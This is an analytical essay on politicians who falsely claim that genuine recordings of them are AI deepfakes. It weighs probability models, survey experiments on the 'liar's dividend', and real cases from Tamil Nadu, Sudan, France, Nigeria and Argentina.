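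A denial is some evidence of innocence if guilty officials sometimes confess or keep quiet. In the case where the recording puts the probability of guilt at 71%, a denial lowers it only to 69% if every innocent official and nine in ten guilty ones would deny the recording. If only half of the guilty would deny it, the probability falls to 56%. For that many guilty officials not to deny it, they would have to fear the consequences of lying, perhaps because they expected an examiner to expose them. Reliable authentication would therefore make an innocent official's denial more believable, even before an examiner had reported.

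Repeating claims that listeners can't verify may not help them find out the truth. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models listeners who are unsure of both the facts and the speaker's motives. A speaker who wants them to make the wrong choice sends messages that an honest speaker might send if the facts were different. Even after infinitely many messages, listeners can still disagree about the facts.

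A denial can also raise the listener's estimate of f if she learns from it that forgery is possible, but this can happen only once for each listener.

A detailed denial is more informative than a bare one. If a minister says he was in Geneva on the evening of the recording, journalists can check, so the statement is riskier for him if he is lying. Dashti proposes a rule for the International Criminal Court that would use this difference. A party that wants closer scrutiny of a video would have to give a concrete reason for suspecting it, but would not have to prove it fake.

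### When listeners overestimate the risk

The listener doesn't know f and has to estimate it. If she overestimates it, guilty officials can benefit even if no one makes more forgeries. Suppose forgers frame one innocent official in a thousand, but the public believes they frame one in twenty. People would then put the chance that a recorded official is guilty at 33%, when it is really 96%. A public that acts only when guilt is more likely than innocence would excuse all 208 officials on recordings, of whom 200 are guilty and eight are innocent.

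The opposite mistake is just as serious. If forgers frame one innocent official in twenty but the public assumes they frame one in a thousand, the public will condemn 400 innocent officials along with the 200 guilty ones.

Either mistake is hard to correct, because nobody can count the forgeries that fooled everyone. Most people probably judge the risk by the fakes they have heard about, such as scam calls and pornography with celebrities' faces. Those show that convincing fakes are possible, but they are a poor guide to how often forgers frame ministers for bribery.

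Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, argues that a fake need not exist to weaken trust in a genuine recording. For example, a genuine video of a politician using a slur might come out just as the politician's opponents are about to forge one. They cancel the forgery, so no relevant fake exists, but viewers could very easily have been fooled. It seems too broad, however, to say that the mere ability to make fakes does the damage, in the way that a banknote that is easy to counterfeit is harder to trust even when few counterfeits exist. People could doctor photographs long before deepfakes, and it seems implausible that nobody can learn anything from a photograph alone. The ability to make fakes also doesn't explain why they threaten a video of a politician using a slur more than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, when both are equally easy to forge.

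Harris concludes that what matters is how likely relevant and convincing fakes are to exist, which is close to the meaning of f. The minister's statement that the recording "could be AI" is true of almost any recording and shows only that f is above zero. To estimate f, a listener would have to ask who wanted to frame this minister and whether they would have used a fake recording to do it. For the same reason, the share of fakes among all political clips, which Darapaneni and colleagues used, may be a poor guide to the share among recordings of bribery.

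### Do deepfakes make every video less informative?

The philosopher Don Fallis gave the same reasoning in general form in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), which argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. Fallis compared deepfakes to the harmless king snakes that look much like venomous coral snakes. A coral snake's colouring warns predators that it is venomous, but the warning is less reliable where these king snakes also live. As Harris explains the argument, how much the colouring reveals depends on how probable it is in a venomous snake compared with a harmless one. In the bribery example, the corresponding comparison is between 0.10 and f.

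On this account, deepfakes can do harm without deceiving anyone. A viewer may watch a genuine video, believe it and be right, but still not know what happened, because trusting videos would too often have misled her. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trust video partly because faking it used to be slow and expensive, whereas anyone could make a false sketch or statement.

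One reply is that text has always been easy to forge. Anyone could type a confession and put a minister's name under it, just as any speaker can lie. People still learn from documents and from what others tell them by considering where a document came from and who is speaking, and they could do the same with recordings.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that trust in a recording has always rested on the social practices of the people who make, edit and publish recordings, and on the rules that govern those practices. Habgood-Coote takes an example from the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who noted that digital editing made photographs easy to alter without causing a catastrophe, because news organisations treat such alteration as unprofessional and punish it. Habgood-Coote accepts that deceptive deepfakes lower the standing of video, but argues that the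 loss of information Fallis describes is a matter of degree and does not show that people are losing touch with a common reality.

This is a good answer for a broadcaster's own footage, because a camera operator who faked a scene could lose their career, but it is weaker for leaks. Batista was a businessman bargaining with prosecutors, and no professional code governed how he made his recording. A newspaper can check a leak and stake its reputation on it, but readers who distrust the newspaper then have little reason to trust the recording. Before forgery was easy, they might have believed a clear video no matter who published it.

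Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, thinks this loss is more than a matter of degree. Recordings let people correct false statements, and the chance that a recording exists also discourages people from making them. Rini argues that recordings can do this only if viewers need not trust whoever made them. Otherwise, a recording becomes one more piece of testimony and cannot serve as an independent check. Habgood-Coote doubts that such a check has to be independent, since people may be able to test several ordinary sources against one another.

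The disagreement can affect whether the minister takes the bribe, because he has less reason to refuse it if he expects to be able to dismiss a recording. The size of this effect again depends on the forgery rate. At one forgery per thousand innocent officials, he should expect a careful public to believe the recording.

### Paying to create confusion

The worked example takes the forgery rate as given, but a minister with money could raise it, for instance by paying for clumsy forgeries of himself. The genuine recording would then arrive among several that everyone knows to be fake. *Creating confusion* (2021), by the economists Edmond and Lu, studies a more general version of this strategy.

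The model has one politician and many citizens. The politician knows the true state of affairs, and each citizen receives a separate, imperfect report of it. Citizens want their actions to match the truth, and the politician wants to prevent that. He can distort the reports, though doing so lowers his own payoff, and he cannot commit in advance to leaving them alone. The citizens are rational and understand his motives. Losses in the model grow with the square of the error, and the randomness follows a bell curve. Under these assumptions, if citizens respond linearly to their reports, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

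In that equilibrium, the politician makes citizens' beliefs less accurate without misleading them on average. Suppose that people expect some figure to be 0, that the truth is 10, and that the politician moves every report halfway towards what people expect. The reports then average 5, with individual reports typically missing that average by about 2. Citizens who know what he is doing double whatever they hear. Their estimates average 10, which is correct, but doubling also turns the typical miss of 2 into a miss of 4, so more of them will act wrongly. The politician gains from this confusion without getting anyone to believe a particular lie.

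Whether the politician benefits from manipulating information depends on the cost of doing so. In an earlier version of the paper, Edmond and Lu (2018) used the model to interpret the rise of social media, which they argued had both made people's underlying information more precise and lowered the cost of manipulation. If that cost falls below a critical threshold, the politician ends up better off and citizens worse off, despite their better information. If it stays above the threshold and citizens are well enough coordinated, manipulation backfires. Citizens adjust for distortion because he cannot credibly promise honesty, and he still bears the cost of distorting. He would then be willing to pay for something that stopped him from manipulating information, perhaps a statistics office he could not control.

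Voice cloning and video generation reduce the cost of manipulation, so they move politicians towards the threshold. The model does not show whether politicians have crossed it, because the threshold isn't a sum of money comparable to the price of a cloned voice, and it depends on how precise people's information would otherwise be.

The model also fits a leaked recording only loosely. Its politician always wants confusion, but an innocent minister facing a forgery would want people to recognize it as fake. A minister who visibly spread confusion might also look guilty. The model has no rival politician who could distort reports in the other direction. Its citizens understand the politician's incentives perfectly, so they can't overestimate how much forgery there is, as a frightened public might. The published version does consider journalists who share the citizens' aims, and citizens who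 start from different beliefs.

In the basic model, citizens also cannot choose to have a claim checked, and the politician has no police. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) includes both in its model of a sender who addresses a mass audience. When checking is easy, bold claims invite scrutiny, so the sender makes vaguer ones. As monitoring improves further, it passes a threshold where falsifying evidence works better than persuasion, and eventually another where repression does. For a minister who controls the police, better authentication could therefore make silencing the newspaper more attractive than calling its recording a fake.

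## What experiments show when politicians call true evidence fake

A careful listener should give the minister's bare denial little weight, but voters may give it more because they trust him or want a reason to keep supporting him. Researchers can test this by showing people a report of a real scandal, randomly assigning which of the politician's replies they read, and asking what they now think of him.

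### Scandals reported in writing

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind with 15,287 American adults. The experiments used real offensive remarks, mostly about race, ethnicity or gender, by two Democrats (Jesse Jackson and John Murtha) and two Republicans (Tim James and Todd Akin). None of the four held or was seeking office when the experiments ran. Participants usually read a transcript, but in two experiments about half watched the remark on video.

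The researchers wrote the replies themselves, modelling them on real politicians' statements, and told participants so afterwards. They tested two strategies. The first, which they call informational uncertainty, appeals to general doubt about the news. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, quotes the line "you can’t know what’s true these days with so much misinformation out there". The Syrian president Bashar al-Assad had said something similar to dismiss an Amnesty International report. The second, oppositional rallying, blames the politician's enemies. In that reply, the politician said that "my opponents would say anything to hurt me" and that his supporters knew who was on their side. Erdoğan did much the same in 2014 when his government blamed Gülen's followers for the leaked calls.

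| Date | Participants | Form of the scandal | Replies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
| May 2021 | 2,518 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying, uncertainty followed by a fact-check |
| October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Uncertainty, plain denial, apology |
| November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |
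| November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | Silence, uncertainty, rallying |

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that they would support the politician, defend him, vote for him and donate to him. Schiff and colleagues combined the four answers into one index and measured changes to it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants' answers vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the group past about 8% of the other participants.

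When people read about the scandal, false claims raised their support for the politician. Across the four experiments that compared replies with silence, the uncertainty reply raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the rallying reply by 0.21. In February 2021, about 44% of those who read a transcript and no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim.

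The gains appeared in every party group. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people who shared the politician's party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. But most of the movement among opponents would probably not have produced votes. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* breaks down the answers from the larger November 2022 experiment. Only about 3% of the other party's supporters said they would support a politician who stayed silent, and a false claim raised this to 6% at most. The main change was from strong to milder disagreement. In the politician's own party, whose supporters an incumbent most needs to keep after a scandal, support rose from 23% to 40% with the uncertainty reply and to 36% with the rallying reply.

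### Scandals on video

In the text experiments, the politician called a written story false and misleading, which politicians could do long before deepfakes. Only participants who watched the video read a reply calling the evidence a deepfake, so the video comparisons are the closer test of a false AI claim. They tested both the uncertainty reply and the rallying reply in February 2021 and again in November 2022. Only the rallying reply in November 2022 reliably raised support, by 0.14 standard deviations.

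Growing awareness of deepfakes might explain the one success. In February 2021, 22% of participants had not heard of them, compared with 8% in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues have since suggested that false deepfake claims could become more effective as awareness spreads. But the uncertainty reply still had no clear effect, although awareness should have helped it most because it appeals directly to doubt about what is real. The later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when appeals to party loyalty may have been unusually effective, and recruited participants through a different company.

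The failures are also not conclusive. In November 2022, the uncertainty reply raised support after a video by 0.063 standard deviations (standard error 0.053) on a version of the index that leaves out donations. That estimate is consistent with no effect, but also with a gain of about 0.17, as large as the average gain for text.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) raises the further problem that participants found half of the American videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have encountered before. Some may even have remembered the scandal and known that the politician had made the remark. A new leak would not have this protection against denial at first, but it would soon become familiar if every news programme repeated it.

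Grohmann and colleagues showed German participants genuine clips of two American state politicians few of them would know. In the clips, Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut, slurred their words and paused while speaking. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

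Participants rated both politicians much higher on leadership ability when they falsely claimed the video was a deepfake than when they apologised. On a seven-point scale, Phelan averaged 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey averaged 4.07 and 3.01. Participants also rated how far they thought the video had been technically manipulated, with 4 meaning "undecided". After the deepfake claim, they leaned towards thinking the Phelan clip was manipulated (5.21) but were close to undecided about Comey's (4.12). The average for Phelan's clip was 4.09 even when he apologised. The survey defined deepfakes just before asking this question, which may have caused some of the doubt.

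The main difficulty is the comparison with an apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted something that makes him look like a poor leader, so the gap includes the harm from confessing as well as any benefit from lying. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that people thinking the video was manipulated accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point effect, or about a sixth. That estimate was exploratory and cannot establish cause, but it is consistent with much of the gap coming from the apology. The politician could also have avoided both confessing and blaming AI by saying nothing, or by saying he was tired.

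Using unknown politicians prevented familiarity from affecting participants' judgments, but it also made the denial matter more than it usually would. Participants had no party loyalty to either politician and didn't know how the two normally spoke, and most were judging slurred speech in a foreign language. Voters at home would know far more about the politicians. Some would be more willing to excuse their own minister, while others would already be familiar with the explanations he tends to give.

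The sample was also small, with 182 people left after Grohmann and colleagues removed careless respondents, and 63% of them were students. A sample of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 standard deviations or more, roughly twice the gains Schiff and colleagues found for text. The difference between falsely claiming a deepfake and apologizing was much larger than this and is unlikely to be a fluke, but its exact size is uncertain. The experiment also provides little evidence about older or less educated voters. It is good evidence that a false deepfake claim can make people doubt a genuine video, but much weaker evidence that such a claim saves a politician's career.

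People other than the politician can also claim that a video is fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It’s Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of Frans Timmermans promoting the European Union's climate programme, the Green Deal. Some then read a fabricated fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake. Both versions made the video seem less credible, and the effect remained three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much.

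This resembles what happened in Turkey, where a state agency as well as Erdoğan declared his calls a montage. A leader who can obtain an official-looking verdict may be better at discrediting true evidence than one who has only his own word. However, the Dutch video contained no scandal, and the false fact-checks did not change support for the Green Deal. Two groups also rated the video's credibility differently even though they had received identical material up to that point, so some of the differences between groups may have been due to chance.

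All three research teams used text or video, but the leaked recordings of Erdoğan, Gruevski and Temer were audio only. Schiff and colleagues left audio as an open question. Experiments with forgeries suggest that people trust audio about as much as other formats. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes one in which fake scandal videos convinced no more people than the same claims in text or audio. These experiments are only a rough guide, because believing a forged recording is different from rejecting a genuine one after the speaker denies it.

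### A false claim compared with a plain denial

Most of these comparisons set the false claim against silence or an apology, but AI's contribution is any advantage the claim has over a plain denial. The October 2021 experiment came closest to measuring that advantage. Participants read one of the four transcripts, followed by the uncertainty reply, a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, or an apology based on one Murtha had made.

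The false claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, while the plain denial did not do reliably better than the apology. These results do not show that mentioning misinformation made the difference, because the false claim beat the plain denial by only 0.06 standard deviations. A gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in six if the two replies worked equally well (p = 0.167). The false claim also lowered belief in the scandal by 0.08 more than the plain denial did, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

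Based on these figures, the estimated extra benefit of claiming misinformation ranges from about −0.03 to 0.15 standard deviations. A modest advantage is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely. For written scandals, much of what researchers call the liar's dividend may simply be the benefit of denial, which politicians already had before voice cloning existed.

AI could still be helping politicians here, because it may have made plain denials more effective too. Once everyone knows that machines can imitate voices, a minister can say "that is not me" and leave listeners to infer that the recording is fake. The false claim and the plain denial would then work equally well, even though AI had helped both. Schiff and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because all their participants in October 2021 already lived with fake news and deepfakes.

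The use of text is a bigger limitation. A plain denial of a written story is plausible because reporters make mistakes, but a plain denial of a video is much harder to believe because viewers have just watched the politician say the words. A deepfake claim explains what they saw, so its advantage over a plain denial should be greatest for recordings. But the October 2021 experiment used no recordings, and the video experiments by Schiff and colleagues and by Grohmann and colleagues didn't include a plain denial. The most useful experiment would show people the same genuine recording, followed by either "I never said that" or "AI made it".

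### Do warnings make people doubt real videos?

If AI helps every kind of denial, people who know about deepfakes should doubt a genuine video more, even when nobody has denied it. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this in 2020. In text above the video, they warned some participants that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said, but did not claim that the video itself was fake.

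In their first experiment, an actor played a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Participants saw either the real recording or a deepfake of it. The warning made them more suspicious of both videos without helping them tell the two apart. On a seven-point scale, it raised their tendency to call the video a deepfake by 0.73 points when it was real and 0.5 points when it was a deepfake.

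The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues analysed only the answers of the 1,925 people who knew his party, since others would not have found the clip surprising. Among these people, 24.2% of those who saw no warning agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who saw one. The warning also reduced the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

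This directly supports the second premise, that the possibility of forgery makes genuine evidence easier to deny. The warning created doubt without the politician saying anything. But it appeared right above the clip, where participants could reasonably have read it as a hint, and both clips contained statements that viewers would find strange. Someone who heard a similar warning on the news a month earlier might react less. The effect on today's voters may also be smaller because most already know about deepfakes and may have some of this doubt without a new warning.

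More recent work suggests that the kind of warning matters. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) gave people brief tips about particular visual flaws in AI-generated images. The tips helped them spot fakes without making them more suspicious of authentic images. The paper contrasts this with another study, in which repeated training about such flaws made people call more images synthetic. So Chesney and Citron's fear that educating the public would help liars seems right about general warnings but may be wrong about specific, practical advice.

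The remedy is fragile, however. The tips depend on visible flaws, which developers keep removing. Participants in the experiment also judged only whether an image was authentic, with no politician to defend or story to believe. Learning to look for extra fingers in a picture will give voters little help in judging a muffled phone call.

### Doubting the evidence and forgiving the politician

If a false claim works by making people doubt the evidence, belief in the scandal should fall as support for the politician rises. In three of the four experiments that compared false claims with silence, Schiff and colleagues found no reliable fall in belief. They suspected the wording of the question, which asked whether people believed "the story about the politician". Some people may have been unsure whether this meant the original report or the politician's own version.

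In the text-only experiment of November 2022, participants were instead asked whether the politician had "really said" the words. Among those who read no reply, 44% believed he had, compared with 36% of those who read the uncertainty reply and 35% of those who read the rallying reply. This is the best evidence in the series that a false claim can change what people think happened. It comes from one experiment with written scandals, so it needs to be repeated with recordings.

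Some people apparently forgave the politician without changing their minds about the facts. In the May 2021 experiment, 42% of those who believed the politician's uncertainty claim said it had affected their support, compared with 8% of those who did not. Yet believing the claim did not correlate with disbelieving the scandal. These participants may have been confused, or expressing loyalty rather than reporting a belief. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that a politician who attacks a story may gain support by looking strong or by seeming to share voters' distrust of the mainstream media.

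Doubt can also leave opinions unchanged, as it did with the Green Deal. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result from a survey experiment, in which labeling policy articles as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

A politician who convinces everyone that a clip is fake may still not recover completely. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. Such clips hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake, although the damage was mostly temporary. A genuine recording of a minister asking for a bribe may also hurt his reputation among people who wrongly dismiss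 it as fake, because they would still have heard him ask.

When Schiff and colleagues compared false claims with silence, they found no reliable effect on whether people trusted the media or thought it reported fairly. Only 23% to 33% of people in the silence groups trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall. In October 2021 trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the false claim than after the apology, but it was also 0.09 lower after the plain denial. The apology may have raised trust by confirming that reporters had been right. A single false claim therefore does not seem to make the next one more effective by lowering trust in the media, though these experiments did not test what happens when politicians make such claims every week.

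### Checking the denial

In May 2021, some participants read the uncertainty reply followed by a fact-check, attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, confirming that the politician had made the comments as originally reported. The false claim alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. With the fact-check, support was 0.012 standard deviations lower than with silence, which is effectively no difference.

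Schiff and colleagues conclude that fact-checking can eliminate the dividend. The result is encouraging but weak, because the dividend in this experiment was small and only borderline significant before the fact-check removed it. The conditions were also ideal, since everyone read the fact-check immediately and the politician did not reply. In Brazil, the police took about five weeks to report on the Temer recording, and his defenders continued to question it afterwards. People may not look for corrections either, since fewer than 2% of the May 2021 participants clicked on further resources about spotting fake news and deepfakes.

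Fact-checks also protect politicians from forgeries. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fake evidence of sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. The fake videos substantially damaged reputations, but text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Forgers and liars would both find it harder to mislead a public that listened to fact-checkers, though either might exploit that trust with fabricated fact-checks like those in the Dutch experiment.

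### From survey answers to removal from office

The experiments probably make denial look easier than it is. In these studies, the politician replies almost as soon as participants learn of the scandal, no witness contradicts him, and no rival repeats the accusation. Schiff and colleagues also removed news banners from their videos so that participants would not judge the outlet. In public, however, people rely heavily on the source and on their own politics, as *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found in replies to a forged recording of a Sudanese general.

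Other features could make the experiments underestimate the dividend. The politicians had left public life, so participants had little reason to protect them, whereas a minister in office has loyal supporters, friendly broadcasters and a party that can repeat his denial. The scandals involved offensive remarks rather than bribes or violence. Voters may demand better evidence before abandoning someone over a serious crime, which would help the liar, or they may be less willing to take a risk on him. The American video comparisons use data from 2021 and 2022, before realistic video generators became widely available, so the failure of most deepfake claims then is a poor guide to how well they would work now.

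Votes are hard to predict from survey support. Someone who says she would support a politician may stay home on election day or prefer another candidate once she has a choice. A small gain in support could still decide a close race, but an average gain of 0.2 standard deviations could come from many people softening their opposition without any of them changing their vote.

These samples did not include the people who can remove a national leader between elections, such as the allies on whom Temer and Gruevski depended. Those people can commission experts, question witnesses and work out what they would lose if the leader fell. A denial that raises his poll numbers may persuade them to wait, and this is the most plausible way the survey effect could help him survive. They would then have months to change their minds. Gruevski resigned eleven months after the first recordings came out, whereas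 Hameleers and Marquart followed their participants for three days.

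## Officials who blamed AI for recordings of themselves

A politician who blames AI in a real scandal may have to keep doing so for months while analysts test the file, witnesses come forward and party leaders decide what to do. Since 2023, politicians or their aides in at least six countries have blamed AI for a damaging or embarrassing recording.

### Tamil Nadu, 2023: two clips of one minister

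In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released a recording that he attributed to the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan. The BJP governed India but was in opposition in Tamil Nadu, where Thiagarajan's party, the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), was in power. The 26-second clip was of poor quality, and in it a voice appeared to accuse DMK members of illegally amassing $3.6 billion, according to Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023). In a transcription by the magazine Swarajya, the voice named "Udhay and Sabaree", apparently the son and son-in-law of the chief minister, M. K. Stalin.

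Thiagarajan called the clip "fabricated" and "machine-generated". He told his Twitter followers never to trust audio "without an attributable source" and pointed to recent AI songs imitating Drake and The Weeknd. He also published his own analysis, which treated distortions in the sound as signs of a deepfake. These distortions are weak evidence, since recording on a hidden phone or repeated copying can also distort real speech.

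On 25 April Annamalai released a second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer, in which the voice criticised the DMK and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan blamed a "blackmail gang" that wanted to divide his party and noted that nobody had admitted to being the source.

Rest of World sent both clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service run by the human rights organisation Witness that finds specialists to test suspicious files. Three teams examined the clips independently. All three judged the second authentic but disagreed about the first.

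Researchers at the University of Naples Federico II compared each clip with 50 minutes of clean speech from three of Thiagarajan's public talks. The second clip stayed within their limit for a genuine voice throughout. The first started within the limit but later exceeded it, possibly because of noise. The detection company Reality Defender called the first clip "very likely fake" because several words were lost, as if voice-conversion software had failed to pronounce them. A team at the company DeepMedia could not decide whether the first clip was real. It was 87% confident that the second was genuine, partly because text-to-speech systems of the time would have struggled to produce English so well in a southern Indian accent, an argument that would be much weaker today.

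The analysts authenticated the clip that embarrassed Thiagarajan but reached no conclusion about the one that alleged corruption. The authenticated clip makes the other somewhat more believable, because it suggests that the leaker had access to his private conversations, but it does not show that he said anything about $3.6 billion.

In May Stalin moved Thiagarajan from finance to information technology, a less powerful ministry. Nothing proves that the clips caused the move. But the voice in the first clip accused people close to Stalin rather than Thiagarajan himself. The party therefore had reason to support the denial in public, and Stalin had reason to distrust Thiagarajan if he privately thought the voice was real.

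Annamalai soon had to dispute a recording of himself, a clip called "BJP Files" that DMK supporters circulated. He said that somebody had cut and pasted it from a podcast interview. According to Swarajya, he supported this by sharing a video that played the clip and the podcast one after the other. Someone whose words were edited can sometimes prove it by producing the original recording, but there may be no original if the voice was cloned.

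### Sudan, 2023: a denial that few repliers accepted

Three months after war broke out between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, a recording circulated in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two associates, Nour Al-Daem Taha and Abdelwahab Jameel, made contentious remarks about the 2018 revolution and prominent political leaders. In July 2023 Ardol posted a "joint public statement" with Taha on X, saying that their opponents had made the recording with AI. He argued that samples of their voices were publicly available and that it was now easy to imitate anyone, "even those who are deceased". Others investigated the recording and found that it was authentic.

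*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* analysed 105 of the most-liked text replies to this post, excluding those with profanity. About 91% distrusted Ardol's statement, 2.9% expressed uncertainty and 1.9%, or two replies, accepted it.

The study also classified the reasons given in the distrustful replies, counting up to three per reply. The most common, at 35.2% of all reasons counted, was disbelief that AI had made the recording. Judging by the percentages, about 45 of the 96 distrustful replies gave this reason. One person pointed out that the recording had three speakers, a satellite navigation system in the background and a moment when two voices overlapped, which seemed too difficult for the AI of the time. Others told Ardol to stand by his words or cited his reputation. A few thought he was too unimportant for anyone to forge a recording of him.

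These replies are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion. People who answer a politician in public tend to be more political and more outspoken than those who only read the post, and X's algorithm influences who sees it. The "distrusting" label also covered the whole statement, so it grouped people who had assessed the recording with people who just disliked Ardol. Supporters who quietly accepted his excuse would not appear in the sample. Still, the study shows that blaming AI for a recording can fail badly with a hostile audience, even in a country with little access to detection tools.

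Another false claim in the same war was much more successful. Supporters of the army said that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that new footage of him was fake. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of him after his supposed death, 52.6% believed the video was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

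The difference may come from what people wanted to believe. Many Sudanese had reason to hope that Hemedti was dead, as a punishment or because it might end the war, while few of those who replied to Ardol seem to have wanted to help him. The two samples are too different for an exact comparison. Still, the AI claim that spread came from the enemies of the man in the video, as in Gabon in 2019, and he gained nothing from it.

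### Washington, Paris and Abuja: denials of embarrassing videos

In September 2025, a video circulated of someone throwing objects out of an upper window of the White House. President Trump's staff treated it as real and linked it to maintenance work. Trump then said it was probably AI and suggested that he might blame AI in future if something really bad happened, according to the marketing agency Winsome Marketing's blog.

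The video showed no obvious wrongdoing, so Trump had no penalty to escape, and the incident is not evidence of whether his denial worked. His remark about the future may have been a joke, but it shows that he understood the tactic and did not mind saying so. It could also make the tactic less useful to him, because listeners who remember it would expect him to blame AI whether or not a recording was genuine. Trump's government was soon on the other side of a similar dispute when, according to the opinion site Liberty Nation, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, questioned a video of an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean.

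A similar claim had already failed in France. In May 2025 a video appeared to show Brigitte Macron pushing her husband, President Emmanuel Macron, in the face as they prepared to leave their plane. A French political journalist told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that a senior adviser to the president had at first suggested to reporters that the video might be AI-generated. The president's office admitted the video was genuine after the Associated Press published it in full. The claim had little chance of lasting because a major news agency could vouch for the footage.

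In February 2026, the media team of Adams Oshiomhole, a Nigerian senator, said that a viral foot-massage video was AI-generated. The woman in the video replied on Instagram, "Video wasn't AI but okay, believe your senator." Fact-checkers at The Whistler rejected the team's claim partly because of her response. They also ran the video through detection tools, which found no signs of AI. Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* concluded only that there was too little evidence to call the video AI-generated, which is a weaker claim than its title. A lack of evidence of AI does not prove a recording genuine, and the woman's reply was probably better evidence than the scans. In a bribery case, though, the only other person in the room may be equally guilty and have good reason to support the denial.

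### Argentina, 2025–2026: a police laboratory cannot decide

The Argentine case had much higher stakes. In August 2025 the journalist Mauro Federico released recordings attributed to Diego Spagnuolo, the head of Argentina's disability agency, ANDIS, under President Javier Milei. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *ANDIS bribery scandal*, the recordings allegedly dated from August to October 2024, and the speaker described kickbacks involving a drug distributor, laboratories and national government officials. Prosecutors had reportedly shelved an earlier complaint about the agency's medicine purchases for lack of evidence, so the recordings could lead to a case where that complaint had not.

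The government removed Spagnuolo within days. In November 2025, after months of silence, he hired a new lawyer, Mauricio D'Alessandro, and began to argue that the recordings were false and had been manipulated with AI, according to La Nación's *Qué dijo Diego Spagnuolo*. El Cronista reported that by then prosecutors were accusing him of leading a criminal organisation that defrauded the state, which he denied.

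The denial came too late to save his job, but it could still affect the criminal case. An appeals court ruled that the trial judge had relied on unverified assumptions when he rejected a challenge to the recordings. Two of its judges noted that the investigation began with news reports based on those same recordings, and that nobody had yet established whether they had been edited or generated with AI. The third judge, Farah, disagreed. According to La Voz de San Justo, he thought the recordings contained enough verifiable details to justify going ahead.

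Under Farah's argument, prosecutors could use a doubtful recording to find other evidence, such as a payment mentioned in it. But a judge may exclude evidence that investigators found only because of an unlawful recording, even if the recording is genuine.

Spagnuolo's lawyers submitted a private report from Spain that put the probability of AI manipulation at 65%. They suggested that somebody had combined conversations recorded in public places with parts of telephone calls, according to El Día's *CAUSA ANDIS*. The defence later tried to stop an official examination of 58 files, objecting to the inclusion of new recordings. Judge Ariel Lijo rejected the request, La Voz de San Justo's *Causa ANDIS* reported. A defendant can reasonably object to files of unknown origin, though it may look suspicious to oppose testing recordings he calls fake.

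The forensic laboratory of the Gendarmería Nacional, a federal security force, examined the recordings. Its final report, submitted on 12 November 2026, did not settle the dispute. Examiners first set aside 43 of the 58 files because of their length, and only 14 met the conditions for the later stages, according to M24Digital's *Gendarmería no pudo confirmar que los audios sean de Spagnuolo* (2026). They found sudden breaks in the sound waves and changes in background noise, which might indicate cuts. They also found signs that someone had played the recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on another device.

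Because of that second recording, the examiners could not compare the voice with a known sample of Spagnuolo's, as their speaker-identification software was not calibrated for such files. They heard breathing, pauses and changes in intonation typical of human speech, but could not rule out AI. According to Perfil's *Causa ANDIS* (2026), the examiners also said that the chain of custody, the record of who had handled the material, had been broken before the files reached them.

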